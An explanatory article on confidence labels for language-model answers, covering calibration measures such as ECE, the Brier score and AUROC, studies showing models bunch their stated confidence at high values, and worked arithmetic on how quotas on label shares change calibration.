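# Quotas on confidence labels and their effect on model calibration

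## What are confidence labels, calibration and quotas?

A confidence label is a word or number that indicates how likely an answer is to be right. Weather forecasters use one when they give a "70% chance" of rain, and language models, the AI systems that produce text, will add one to almost any answer when asked. A quota is a rule, set in advance, on the share of answers that must or may receive each label. For example, a quota might allow a model to label at most ten of its fifty answers "high".

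Without a quota, models tend to give most of their answers one of a few high confidence labels, and a label that covers nearly everything does little to help a user decide which answers to check. Requiring models to spread their answers across the labels might make the labels informative again, or it might only move answers from one label to another without giving the user any new information. No published experiment appears to have put an explicit quota on a model's confidence labels, so the arguments for and against quotas rest on arithmetic, theory, and the experience of offices, armies and classrooms that fixed the distribution of their ratings.

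### Labels and accuracy

Confidence labels can be numbers or words. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asked models for a whole number from 0 to 100 in a separate request after each answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offered models ten phrases, each tied to a range of probabilities, such as "Unlikely" for 0.3 to 0.4, "Likely" for 0.6 to 0.7, and "Almost certain" for 0.9 to 1.0.

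The reporter is the person or model that gives the labels. The reporter's belief is its own probability that an answer is right. The label may differ from this belief. For example, a reporter who privately gives an answer even odds can still write "90%". For a language model, "belief" means the best estimate of correctness available to the model, and does not imply an inner life.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its answer has a 0.9 chance of being right, on 30 a 0.7 chance and on 10 a 0.5 chance. The model has three labels, high, medium and low, which stand for 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and its beliefs match the true chances. If it labels every answer honestly, the expected result looks like this:

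| Label | Stated probability | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 0.9 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 0.7 |
| Low | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| All | | 100 | 80 | 0.8 |

Confidence labels are calibrated when the share of right answers under each label equals the probability written on the label. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives the example of a program that reads tumour scans. The program is calibrated if 40% of the scans to which it assigns a 40% chance of malignancy turn out to be malignant.

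The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which Hartline and colleagues trace to work by Foster and Vohra in 1997. Write p for the probability a label states, q for the accuracy of the answers under it, and w for the share of all answers it covers. Then, summing over the labels,

ECE = Σ w · |p − q|

The ECE for the table above is zero. When the labels are numbers from 0 to 100, researchers usually group them into bins first. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) used ten equal-width bins and compared the average stated confidence in each bin with the accuracy there.

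A second model might give the same 100 answers but write 0.99 where the first writes 0.9, 0.95 where the first writes 0.7, and 0.90 where the first writes 0.5. Its ECE would be 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 0.169. Its labels would overstate its accuracy by about 17 percentage points on average.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The overconfident model's numbers are bad, but it sorts its answers into the same three groups, in the same order, as the honest model. Ordering ability is the extent to which labels put right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the labels' numerical values. Researchers commonly measure it with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher label than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Random labelling gives 0.5 and perfect sorting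 gives 1.

Both models in the example reach 0.71. Even a reporter whose every label is honest can score this low, because an answer with a 0.9 chance of being right still has a 0.1 chance of being wrong, which is why 6 of the 20 wrong answers are labelled "high". Real values vary a good deal. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), which covers 33 models on a broad multiple-choice exam, reports 0.503 for Gemini 2.0 Flash on "social" questions and 0.869 for Gemma 4 31B on "applied" ones.

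A recalibration map converts stated confidence into observed accuracy, and a researcher fits it on answers whose correctness is known. Such a map can completely correct the overconfident model's calibration by converting 0.99 to 0.9, 0.95 to 0.7 and 0.90 to 0.5. However, it cannot improve how well the labels sort correct answers from wrong ones, because Shen proves that any strictly increasing map leaves the AUROC unchanged. Gemma3-1B, one of the small models in the study, had an ECE of 0.687 on grade-school science questions. A two-parameter map fitted on 200 questions reduced the ECE to 0.030, but the AUROC stayed at 0.516. The repaired labels were therefore nearly calibrated and still nearly useless for deciding which answers to trust.

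Resolution is a close relative of ordering ability. It measures how far accuracy differs from one label to another. With a for the accuracy over all answers,

Resolution = Σ w · (q − a)²

In the example, resolution is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.3², or 0.018, for both the honest and the overconfident model. Unlike ordering ability, resolution ignores direction. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982), a review of ways to decompose forecasting scores, gives the example of an analyst who forecasts even tenths (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on) whenever the Dow Jones average is going to rise and odd tenths whenever it is not. These forecasts make no sense as probabilities, but their resolution is perfect because anyone who knew the code could tell from them whether the market would rise. A user can benefit from ordering ability just by assuming that higher labels are better, but would need a full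 recalibration map to benefit from all of the resolution.

Resolution doesn't measure where the labels fall relative to the probabilities at which people act. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study of how people learn probability judgment from AI, gives an example with two calibrated reporters of equal resolution. The first reports 0 or 1 on a third of cases and 0.5 on the rest. The second reports either roughly 0.21 or roughly 0.79 on every case. The first is more useful to someone who acts on any probability above 0.25, and the second to someone who acts only above 0.5.

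### The Brier score and its three parts

Calibration and resolution meet in a single number that a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau devised. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was troubled that forecasters who knew how their office graded them were "playing the system", issuing whatever forecast would grade well even when they expected something else. His remedy was the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. For N answers, with y equal to 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

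Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. Brier's own version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the range of the formula here. In the ten rain forecasts he used as an illustration, the forecaster scored 0.19 on that scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and someone who put the chance of rain at 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42.

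The score splits into parts. Yates credits the first split to Sanders in 1963 and the form most psychologists use to Murphy in 1973; *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* sets out the algebra. Among the answers under one label, a share q are right and cost (1 − p)² each, and the others cost p² each. Their average cost is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the label's squared calibration gap. The second is the scatter of right and wrong answers that remains under the label, and averaging it over all labels gives a(1 − a) − Σ w · (q − a)². Put together:

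Brier score = Σ w · (p − q)² − Σ w · (q − a)² + a(1 − a)

Statisticians call the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is a calibration error with the gaps squared, so despite the name, a high value is bad. Uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right, so the choice of labels can't change it. In the example it is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16.

Two more reporters give all 100 answers the same confidence. One labels every answer "high", and the other ignores the three labels and writes 0.8, the average accuracy, on each answer.

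| Reporter | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (0.9, 0.7, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.142 | 0.71 |
| Overconfident (0.99, 0.95, 0.90) | 0.169 | 0.040 | 0.018 | 0.182 | 0.71 |
| "High" on every answer | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* interprets reliability and resolution as differences between Brier scores. Reliability is how much a reporter's score would fall after recalibration. In the Brier column, the overconfident model would drop from 0.182 to 0.142. Resolution is how far the recalibrated score is below the score from always reporting the average, here 0.142 against 0.160. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) offers a rule of thumb that a useful forecast should have a Brier score below its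 own uncertainty term. The overconfident model fails that test even though its labels contain information, so it is worth checking what recalibration would do before discarding a set of labels. Zhu and Ebert, two meteorologists, note that statistical correction can always repair reliability but can never add resolution.

### Honest reports and proper scores

Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they believe, a property now called propriety. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster who states her belief can expect a score at least as good as she would from any other report. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

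The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes three lines. Let b be the belief and p the report.

1. The expected score is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p².
2. This equals (p − b)² + b(1 − b).
3. The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = b.

A reporter who believes 0.7 and says 0.9 therefore adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the expected penalty of 0.21 for an honest report. Without the squaring, the penalty would be the plain distance between report and outcome, and the same reporter would do better to claim certainty, because the expected penalty would be 0.30 for saying 1 and 0.42 for saying 0.7.

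With only three labels, the reporter cannot always state its exact belief. The second line of the proof still applies. The penalty for a report is its squared distance from the belief, so the nearest label is the best choice. With labels at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, beliefs above 0.8 should be labeled "high" and beliefs below 0.6 should be labeled "low". The proof assumes that the reporter can choose each answer's label independently of the others, which a quota prevents.

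### Calibration is cheap

In the last row of the table, the reporter who writes 0.8 on every answer has an ECE of zero, but a user learns nothing from that label about any single answer. Anyone who knows the average accuracy and repeats it is calibrated by construction. Weather forecasters call the equivalent a climatological forecast, and Gneiting and Raftery remark that such forecasts are calibrated but often lack sharpness, meaning that their probabilities stay vague. The average is only information about the whole set, but Yates rightly points out that knowing it is still a kind of knowledge. A banker, for example, could guess the default rate on personal loans far better than a layperson could.

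On a finite sample, the constant reporter beats the honest one on measured ECE instead of tying with it. Hartline and colleagues take a case where the true probabilities vary between one third and two thirds. A truthful reporter gives every case a different number, so each number is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1, and the measured ECE is at least one third. If the reporter always says 0.5, the ECE shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. Coarse labels reduce this problem but don't remove it. In the 100-answer example, the honest reporter's "low" label covers only ten answers, and chance alone will move their accuracy an average of about 12 percentage points away from 0.5. Across all three labels, such chance deviations give honest labels an expected measured ECE of about 0.05, against about 0.03 for a constant 0.8. A developer who compared the two on ECE alone, using one batch of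 100 answers, would usually pick the uninformative constant.

The mistake happens in practice. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examines an experiment on image classifiers. The original study had recommended a recalibration method for its strikingly low calibration error. For each image class, the method sorts predictions into bins and replaces each prediction with the frequency observed in its bin. On a standard set of images in 100 classes, it cut the calibration part of the Brier score to less than a tenth of its former value. But accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%, and the overall Brier score rose to more than two and a half times its former value.

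In 1950, Brier wrote that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies was not enough to show that forecasts were useful, because one also had to know how often the forecaster used each category. A quota on confidence labels controls how often each category is used, by fixing the share of answers under each label.

### Kinds of quota

The strictest quota fixes the exact share of each label. For example, of 100 answers, 20 must be labelled "high", 50 "medium" and 30 "low". Economists have studied such rules in the abstract. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) describes a decision-maker who depends on an adviser with a stake in the decision. The decision-maker commits in advance to how often each action will occur, whatever the adviser reports about its preferences or the information it can supply.

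A cap is looser because it limits only one label, usually the top one. If the cap is 20 "high" answers, a reporter who is sure of only five can mark just those five "high". A floor sets a minimum for a label, such as at least ten answers marked "low".

The third possibility is a price. The reporter may depart from the target shares but pays for it, for example by having this quantity added to its Brier score:

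λ · Σ (actual share − target share)²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the quota's shares. When λ is zero there is no quota, and as it grows the rule approaches a requirement to match the shares exactly. A penalty would suit training, because developers already use a numerical score to adjust the model, while a cap is easier to write into a prompt.

Each of these rules applies to a batch, the set of answers whose labels must match the required shares. Small batches vary in difficulty. If 60% of the questions in a long stream are easy, a batch of 20 will contain 12 easy ones on average, but 10 or 14 would not be unusual. A rule that requires the same shares in every batch ignores this variation. A long-run quota allows for it, because a surplus of "high" labels today can offset a shortage next week. *Discounted quotas* (Frankel, 2016) extends the idea to an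 endless series of decisions by fixing the expected number of times each action is taken, with later decisions counting for less.

The worded prompt described earlier gives the model one question and one answer at a time, so the model has no record of how many "high" labels it has already used. A quota would therefore require either showing the model the whole batch before it labels anything or giving it a running count.

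Quotas also differ in what their labels mean. A label with a fixed meaning, such as "90%" or "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)", implies a specific level of accuracy, however many answers carry it. A quota on such a label adds a second requirement, which can conflict with the first depending on how the prescribed shares compare with those that honest labelling would produce (60, 30 and 10 in the running example). A relative label, such as "top fifth", has a built-in quota but implies no probability, so its calibration can't be assessed until someone attaches a number to it. The right number depends on the difficulty of the questions. The top fifth of an easy batch may be right 95% of the time and the top fifth of a hard one barely half the time, so a user who wants a probability from a relative label needs a recalibration map fitted on questions of similar difficulty.

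## How do language models use confidence labels when nothing fixes the shares?

When language models can use any confidence label, they give most of their answers one of a few high labels. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, measured this in six models on three test sets: multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Each prompt asked for an answer and a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). No model used more than 28 of the 101 numbers, and each model's three most common numbers made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its reports. The table gives averages over the three test sets.

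| Model | Commonest report | Share of reports | Accuracy at that report | Accuracy overall | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 81% | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 76% | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 79% | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 72% | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.79 |
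| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 68% | 0.17 | 0.74 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. These answers account for 0.684 × 0.21, or 0.144, of its ECE of 0.15. A user also learns very little from a label of 100, because the model was right on 78% of all the questions. For each of the other five models, answers with the model's most common label were only 3 or 4 percentage points more accurate than its answers overall.

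The models' ability to rank right answers above wrong ones held up better than their calibration. Dai and Wang report AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.88, well above the 0.5 of random labelling, but two of these values can't be right. The paper's other figures imply that Gemini gave the label 100 to about 69% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones. Those answers tie, so even a perfect ordering of the rest would give an AUROC of about 0.57, not the reported 0.79. The same arithmetic limits Qwen3-30B to about 0.64, against a reported 0.74. Calculating the limits separately for each test set raises them slightly, but not to the reported values.

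Other studies support a weaker version of the finding. Bunched labels usually do somewhat better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, but how much better depends on the model. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested 11 models on factual questions and found average AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.66 for stated confidence on two of their test sets. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found 0.66 for Qwen3-32B over four classification tasks. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes some small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, that do worse. They report near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, and their labels barely separate right answers from wrong ones.

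Bunching limits where a user can set a confidence cut-off, even when higher confidence still goes with higher accuracy. When Qwen3-32B classified film reviews as positive or negative, it used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its reports were exactly 95. Suppose a user wants to discard the least confident answers until the rest are at least 98% accurate. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that discarding 23.6% of the answers left the rest 97.9% accurate, and that the next available cut-off discarded 39.7%.

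Merdjanovska and colleagues then recovered finer labels from the same reports. A language model writes text in small units called tokens, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. They averaged over all the digits the model might have written, weighting each by its probability, rather than taking a written "95" at face value. This produced 630 distinct values instead of eight, and the user could reach 98% accuracy by discarding 28.1% of the answers. Over all four tasks, though, the ECE only fell from 0.235 to 0.234. The finer labels were more useful for choosing a cut-off, but they were as overconfident as before.

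### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang also varied the range of the confidence scale and found that 0–20 worked best. Their main measure was metacognitive efficiency, which compares how well confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well the model performs the underlying task. A value of 1 means the labels lose none of the available information. The average over seven models (the six above and an older, smaller one) rose from 0.76 on the 0–100 scale to 0.82 on the 0–20 scale. The ECE of each of the six main models fell by 0.02 to 0.04. Answer accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, so the gain came from the labels.

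Part of the explanation may be that 95 on the old scale corresponds to 19 on the new one, which is not a round number. On the exam questions, the share of GPT-5.2's reports that were multiples of five fell from 94.2% to 61.3%. The 0–5 scale had the lowest efficiency for every model, so coarser scales aren't better in general. Quotas would probably use only a handful of labels, so they may have the same problem.

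In one condition, the models had to report their confidence on a scale from 60, which now meant no confidence at all, to 100. This pushed their reports closer to the top, although a model using the new scale correctly would have put its doubtful answers in the 60s and 70s. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's reports spanned about 3 points, compared with about 12 on the ordinary scale. Its efficiency fell from 0.92 to 0.69 and its ECE doubled to 0.16. All six models got worse on both measures.

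This experiment limited which numbers a model could write, whereas a quota limits how many answers can carry each number. On the 60–100 scale, a model can follow every instruction and still write 100 on every answer. The models mostly followed the instructions, with at most 5.8% of any model's reports falling clearly outside the range. A cap of 20 "high" labels per 100 answers would prevent a model from giving every answer the top label. It would also force the model to compare its answers with one another, which it couldn't do in Dai and Wang's experiment because each prompt contained only one question. Their result shows that redefining the numbers isn't enough to make models spread them out, but it doesn't imply that models would fail to meet a quota.

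*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that carefully choosing the worked examples in a prompt can also keep confidence scores from clustering at a few values, which may help when a user only needs a rough ranking. The paper does not claim that more spread alone would fix the scores, and it found that a prompt's tone can raise confidence without making it more accurate.

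### Calibration of recent models

Newer, stronger models than those in Dai and Wang's study also bunch their labels. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models folders of invented financial documents and asked 41 questions, three times each. Each question required combining facts from several documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. Its confidence averaged 98.5, and 82.9% of its answers were right.

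Anthropic's Fable 5 also gave mostly high labels, with 97 of its 123 answers at 90 or above, but those 97 labels were almost exactly right. They averaged 94.5, and 94.8% of those answers were correct. The sample is small. Sánchez's automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, so the true overconfidence is probably somewhat lower than measured.

Sánchez also ran an easier test, in which models read values off charts. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) ran a much harder one in mathematics. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and state a probability for each before attempting it. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, the model had solved nine of the remaining 87.

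| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reading charts | 97.9% | 97.1% | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Questions on documents | 98.5% | 82.9% | +15.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% | +51.4 |
| Fable 5 | Reading charts | 89.3% | 97.1% | −7.8 |
| Fable 5 | Questions on documents | 91.8% | 89.4% | +2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reading charts | 97.8% | 84.3% | +13.5 |

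Unlike in the other tasks, the probabilities for the conjectures were forecasts of success rather than labels on finished answers, and the model had selected the problems for being solvable. The results still show unusually clearly that probabilities can be poorly calibrated and yet rank problems usefully. The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 0.5 on every problem would have scored, but the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 0.75, and only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably have used the forecasts to decide which problems to try first, although nine successes, some of them on closely linked problems, are thin evidence for the exact AUROC.

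OpenAI's next generation of models remained overconfident on at least one task. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested models that check text for false or unsupported statements. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.18 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.16 for GPT-6 Sol, with ECEs of 0.187 and 0.157. Four other models, specialised for such decisions, had smaller gaps of 0.04 to 0.12.

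Calibration also varies by language. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) tested 23 models of up to 32 billion parameters in seven languages and found that calibration was generally best in English. The confidence numbers that models stated were worse calibrated than the three other measures tested: the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer, the share of repeated attempts that gave the same answer, and worded expressions of doubt. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.561 for stated confidence on exam questions in African languages, against 0.429 for the probability of the answer's token. In English, the two measures had about the same error.

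Stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than token probability. In content moderation, where models flag harmful text, *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that a stated score from 1 to 10 was the better calibrated of the two for every model it tested.

### Why the high labels dominate

One proposed cause is that models picked up a habit of using round numbers from their training text, where such numbers are common. A model asked for a percentage may then give a familiar number without much regard to the question. Dai and Wang tested this with irregular scales. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 available numbers are multiples of five, but those 7 made up between 58% and 68% of each model's reports. Between 8.6% and 21.2% of reports fell clearly outside the range.

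They also looked at the probabilities behind the reports. On the 0–100 scale, two of the models placed over 92% of the probability examined on multiples of five. This second result adds less than it seems to, because the reports come from those probabilities and should agree with them. Neither test measured how often the numbers occur in training text.

A model's stated confidence depends heavily on how the question asks for it, which suggests that the number is partly a habit. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) put a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words and in 80% when it had to give a number, usually 5, the top of the scale. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) asked for confidence in three formats and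 found weak correlations between them, one slightly negative. If each format revealed the same belief, the answers should have agreed much better.

Number habits can explain why a model writes 95 rather than 94, but not why it writes 95 rather than 60, which is just as round. Many researchers attribute the higher number to training. After learning from text, most models are trained further with rewards for answers that people, or models imitating people's judgments, prefer. Terranova and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the models that assign these rewards tend to score confident answers higher. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) cites evidence that such training makes stated overconfidence worse, and *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for training models to be consistent with themselves, cites evidence that reinforcement learning (training by reward) can damage calibration further.

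Terranova and colleagues' own results complicate this account. In their comparison, instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, worsened the calibration of token probabilities but consistently improved that of stated confidence. Part of the reason is that untuned models are poor at following a request for a confidence score, so their stated numbers are a bad baseline. *Wired for Overconfidence* proposes a better test, following one model through each stage of its training to see when the overconfidence appears. Until someone does this on a range of models, it is plausible that rewards cause the high labels, but their effect is not well separated from other possible causes.

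The evidence is better on why models keep using high labels once they start. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three small reasoning models and found that fewer than 5% of the confidence reports were below 0.5 and that even wrong answers mostly had high labels. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that included the Brier score, under which an honest label scores best. The ECE fell, but the AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its reports among a few common values, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy but did not better separate right answers from wrong ones.

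The mathematics of the training method accounts for this. Suppose a model gives a certain label with probability π, that this label would earn an expected reward u, and that the model's labels currently earn J on average. The push that training gives to the label is then

π · (u − J)

Training gives almost no push toward a label the model rarely uses, even if that label would earn far more reward than the current ones. If the model uses the label with probability π = 0.001, the push is a thousandth of the difference in reward. An honest scoring rule therefore isn't enough to undo bunching when the model seldom uses the labels that the rule would reward. A quota would address this by making the model use its rare labels, although it would not determine which answers should get them.

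The third explanation is that the labels may be high because the questions are easy. This is true for GPT-5.6 Sol on charts. If it were the full explanation, labels would fall as questions got harder, but they fall much too little. When Wang and colleagues moved their trained model from one set of mathematics problems to a harder one, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% and its average confidence by only 9.7%.

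Xia and colleagues found that stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.15 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and 0.61 on PopQA, which asks about many obscure facts. The labels ranked the answers about equally well on both, so the most likely reason for the gap is that accuracy fell but the labels did not change. In the study of hallucination detection, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence among the specialised models and GPT-6 Luna, and the model for only 15%.

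A single calibration figure for a model therefore means little without knowing how hard the questions were. The evidence fits a combination of causes: models habitually favour certain numbers, training may push those numbers upwards, and the resulting confidence is sometimes accurate because the questions are easy.

### When bunching is honest

Suppose each of the 100 answers in the running example had a 0.9 chance of being right. An honest model would label all 100 "high", and its labels would be perfectly calibrated. Any honest model that is equally confident in all its answers will likewise give them the same label, so a lopsided distribution of labels doesn't by itself prove miscalibration. Checking whether bunched labels are honest requires comparing the common label with the accuracy of the answers under it, then looking for differences among those answers that the label hides.

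Fable 5's results on the financial documents pass the first check in the top band, where 97 answers had an average confidence within half a point of their accuracy. The model was overconfident in the next band down, where 20 answers had an average confidence of 86.2 but only 65% were right. Treating each of Sánchez's four confidence bands as a single label gives an overall ECE of about 0.05 and an AUROC of about 0.72, so the labels had some ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, though the model made only 13 errors. GPT-5.6 Sol fails the first check, with an ECE of about 0.16, and its AUROC by band is exactly 0.5 because all its answers fell in one band.

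The second check is whether a model has information that its labels leave out. Qwen3-32B clearly did, because the probabilities of the digits distinguished hundreds of levels of confidence where the stated numbers distinguished eight. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a larger difference in the small models whose labels were close to useless. Researchers trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer was right, and the probes reached AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8 on the same questions.

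A quota could most help a model of this kind, which has an ordering but doesn't report it. But it's uncertain whether the model could use that ordering when choosing its labels, since a probe finds it by reading internal activity directly and learning from answers whose correctness is known. If the model can't, a quota would force it to move some answers to lower labels without a good way to choose which.

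## When does a quota reduce calibration error, and when does it add to it?

A quota forces a reporter to change some of its labels. The changes can reduce calibration error or add to it, depending on how close the required shares are to the right ones and how well the reporter chooses which labels to change. The figures below are expected values calculated for the running example and similar ones, not measurements of a model. Unless stated otherwise, they assume that the reporter labels as accurately as the quota allows, even if it has no incentive to.

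### The least a quota can cost

The expected Brier score of one answer, as derived earlier, is b(1 − b) + (p − b)², where b is the belief and p the label. Averaging over a batch gives

Expected Brier score = mean of b(1 − b) + mean of (p − b)²

The first term is the honest reporter's score, 0.142 in the running example. The second is the average squared distance between labels and beliefs. For a reporter who labels everything "high", this distance is 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.4², or 0.028. The formula assumes beliefs match the true chances, as they do in the example. If a model's beliefs are wrong, b must stand for the true chance.

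The best way to fill a quota is to give the highest labels to the answers with the highest beliefs. To see why, take two answers in the wrong order: the one with the higher belief b₁ has the lower label p₁, and the one with the lower belief b₂ has the higher label p₂. Swapping their labels reduces the sum of the squared distances by

2(b₁ − b₂)(p₂ − p₁)

which is always positive. The reporter can keep swapping until no such pair is left, at which point the labels are in the same order as the beliefs.

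The average squared distance that remains is called the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the beliefs and the quota. It is the least squared movement that turns one distribution into the other. Imagine the beliefs as heaps of sand along a ruler, with 60% of the sand at 0.9, 30% at 0.7 and 10% at 0.5, and the quota as the heaps that someone wants instead. Moving a grain costs the square of the distance it travels, and the squared Wasserstein-2 distance is the average cost per grain under the cheapest plan. On a ruler, the cheapest plan is to list the grains in order, list the wanted positions in order, and match the two lists one to one. In symbols,

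W₂² = ∫₀¹ (B(t) − L(t))² dt

where B(t) is the belief a fraction t of the way up the sorted list of beliefs, and L(t) is the label at the same point in the sorted list of labels. With perfect ordering, therefore,

Expected Brier score = mean of b(1 − b) + W₂²(beliefs, quota)

Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, proved a more general version of this for rules that require a predictor to give every group, such as each gender, the same distribution of predictions. The minimum extra squared error that such a rule adds to the best possible predictor is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between its unconstrained predictions and the required distribution, averaged over the groups. A quota on confidence labels is the case with one group and a distribution chosen in advance. Their exact result assumes that the unconstrained predictions have no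 ties, but it also holds with ties here. If the reporter has the same belief about 60 answers and can label only 40 of them "high", the expected score is the same whichever 40 the reporter picks. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) uses the same sorted-list formula.

### One quota, two reporters

Suppose the quota for the 100 answers is 40 "high", 30 "medium" and 30 "low", although the honest mix is 60/30/10. A reporter who orders the answers perfectly would move 20 from "high" to "medium" and 20 from "medium" to "low". Each of these 40 changes shifts the stated probability by 0.2, so the quota adds 0.4 × 0.2², or 0.016, to the Brier score.

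| Labels | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (60/30/10) | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.142 | 0.71 |
| All "high" | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.50 |
| Quota 40/30/30, perfect ordering | 0.08 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.158 | 0.68 |
| Quota 40/30/30, filled at random | 0.16 | 0.034 | 0 | 0.194 | 0.50 |
| Quota 60/30/10, filled at random | 0.12 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.178 | 0.50 |
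| Quota 50/50/0, perfect ordering | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.150 | 0.66 |

The wrong quota raises the honest reporter's ECE from 0 to 0.08 and its Brier score from 0.142 to 0.158. But it helps a reporter that would otherwise label every answer "high", as long as that reporter can tell which answers are less likely to be correct. Its ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.08 and its Brier score from 0.170 to 0.158. Both reporters end up with the same labels, so the quota's effect depends on the labels each would have given without it.

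The bunched reporter's whole gain in Brier score comes from resolution, which rises from zero to 0.013 as its labels start to reflect an ordering it had not reported before. Its reliability term, which measures calibration error, gets slightly worse, from 0.010 to 0.011, because the quota replaces overconfidence with underconfidence of about the same size. A developer who looked only at the ECE would see a small gain and probably attribute it to the wrong cause.

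A reporter that can't tell which of its answers are more likely to be right does better labelling everything "high" than following either quota. Even with the correct shares, assigning the labels at random raises its ECE from 0.10 to 0.12 and its Brier score from 0.170 to 0.178. The answers under each label are then right 80% of the time. That is 0.1 away from the confidence "high" stands for and 0.3 away from "low", so the error grows when the quota forces the reporter to use "low".

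Most models fall somewhere between perfect ordering and none. Suppose a reporter sorts a random share of the batch perfectly and shuffles the labels among the rest. Its Brier score falls linearly as the sorted share grows. With the correct quota, it scores better than labeling every answer "high" once it sorts more than 22% of the answers. With the 40/30/30 quota, it must sort more than 67%. These break-even points correspond to AUROCs of about 0.55 and 0.62.

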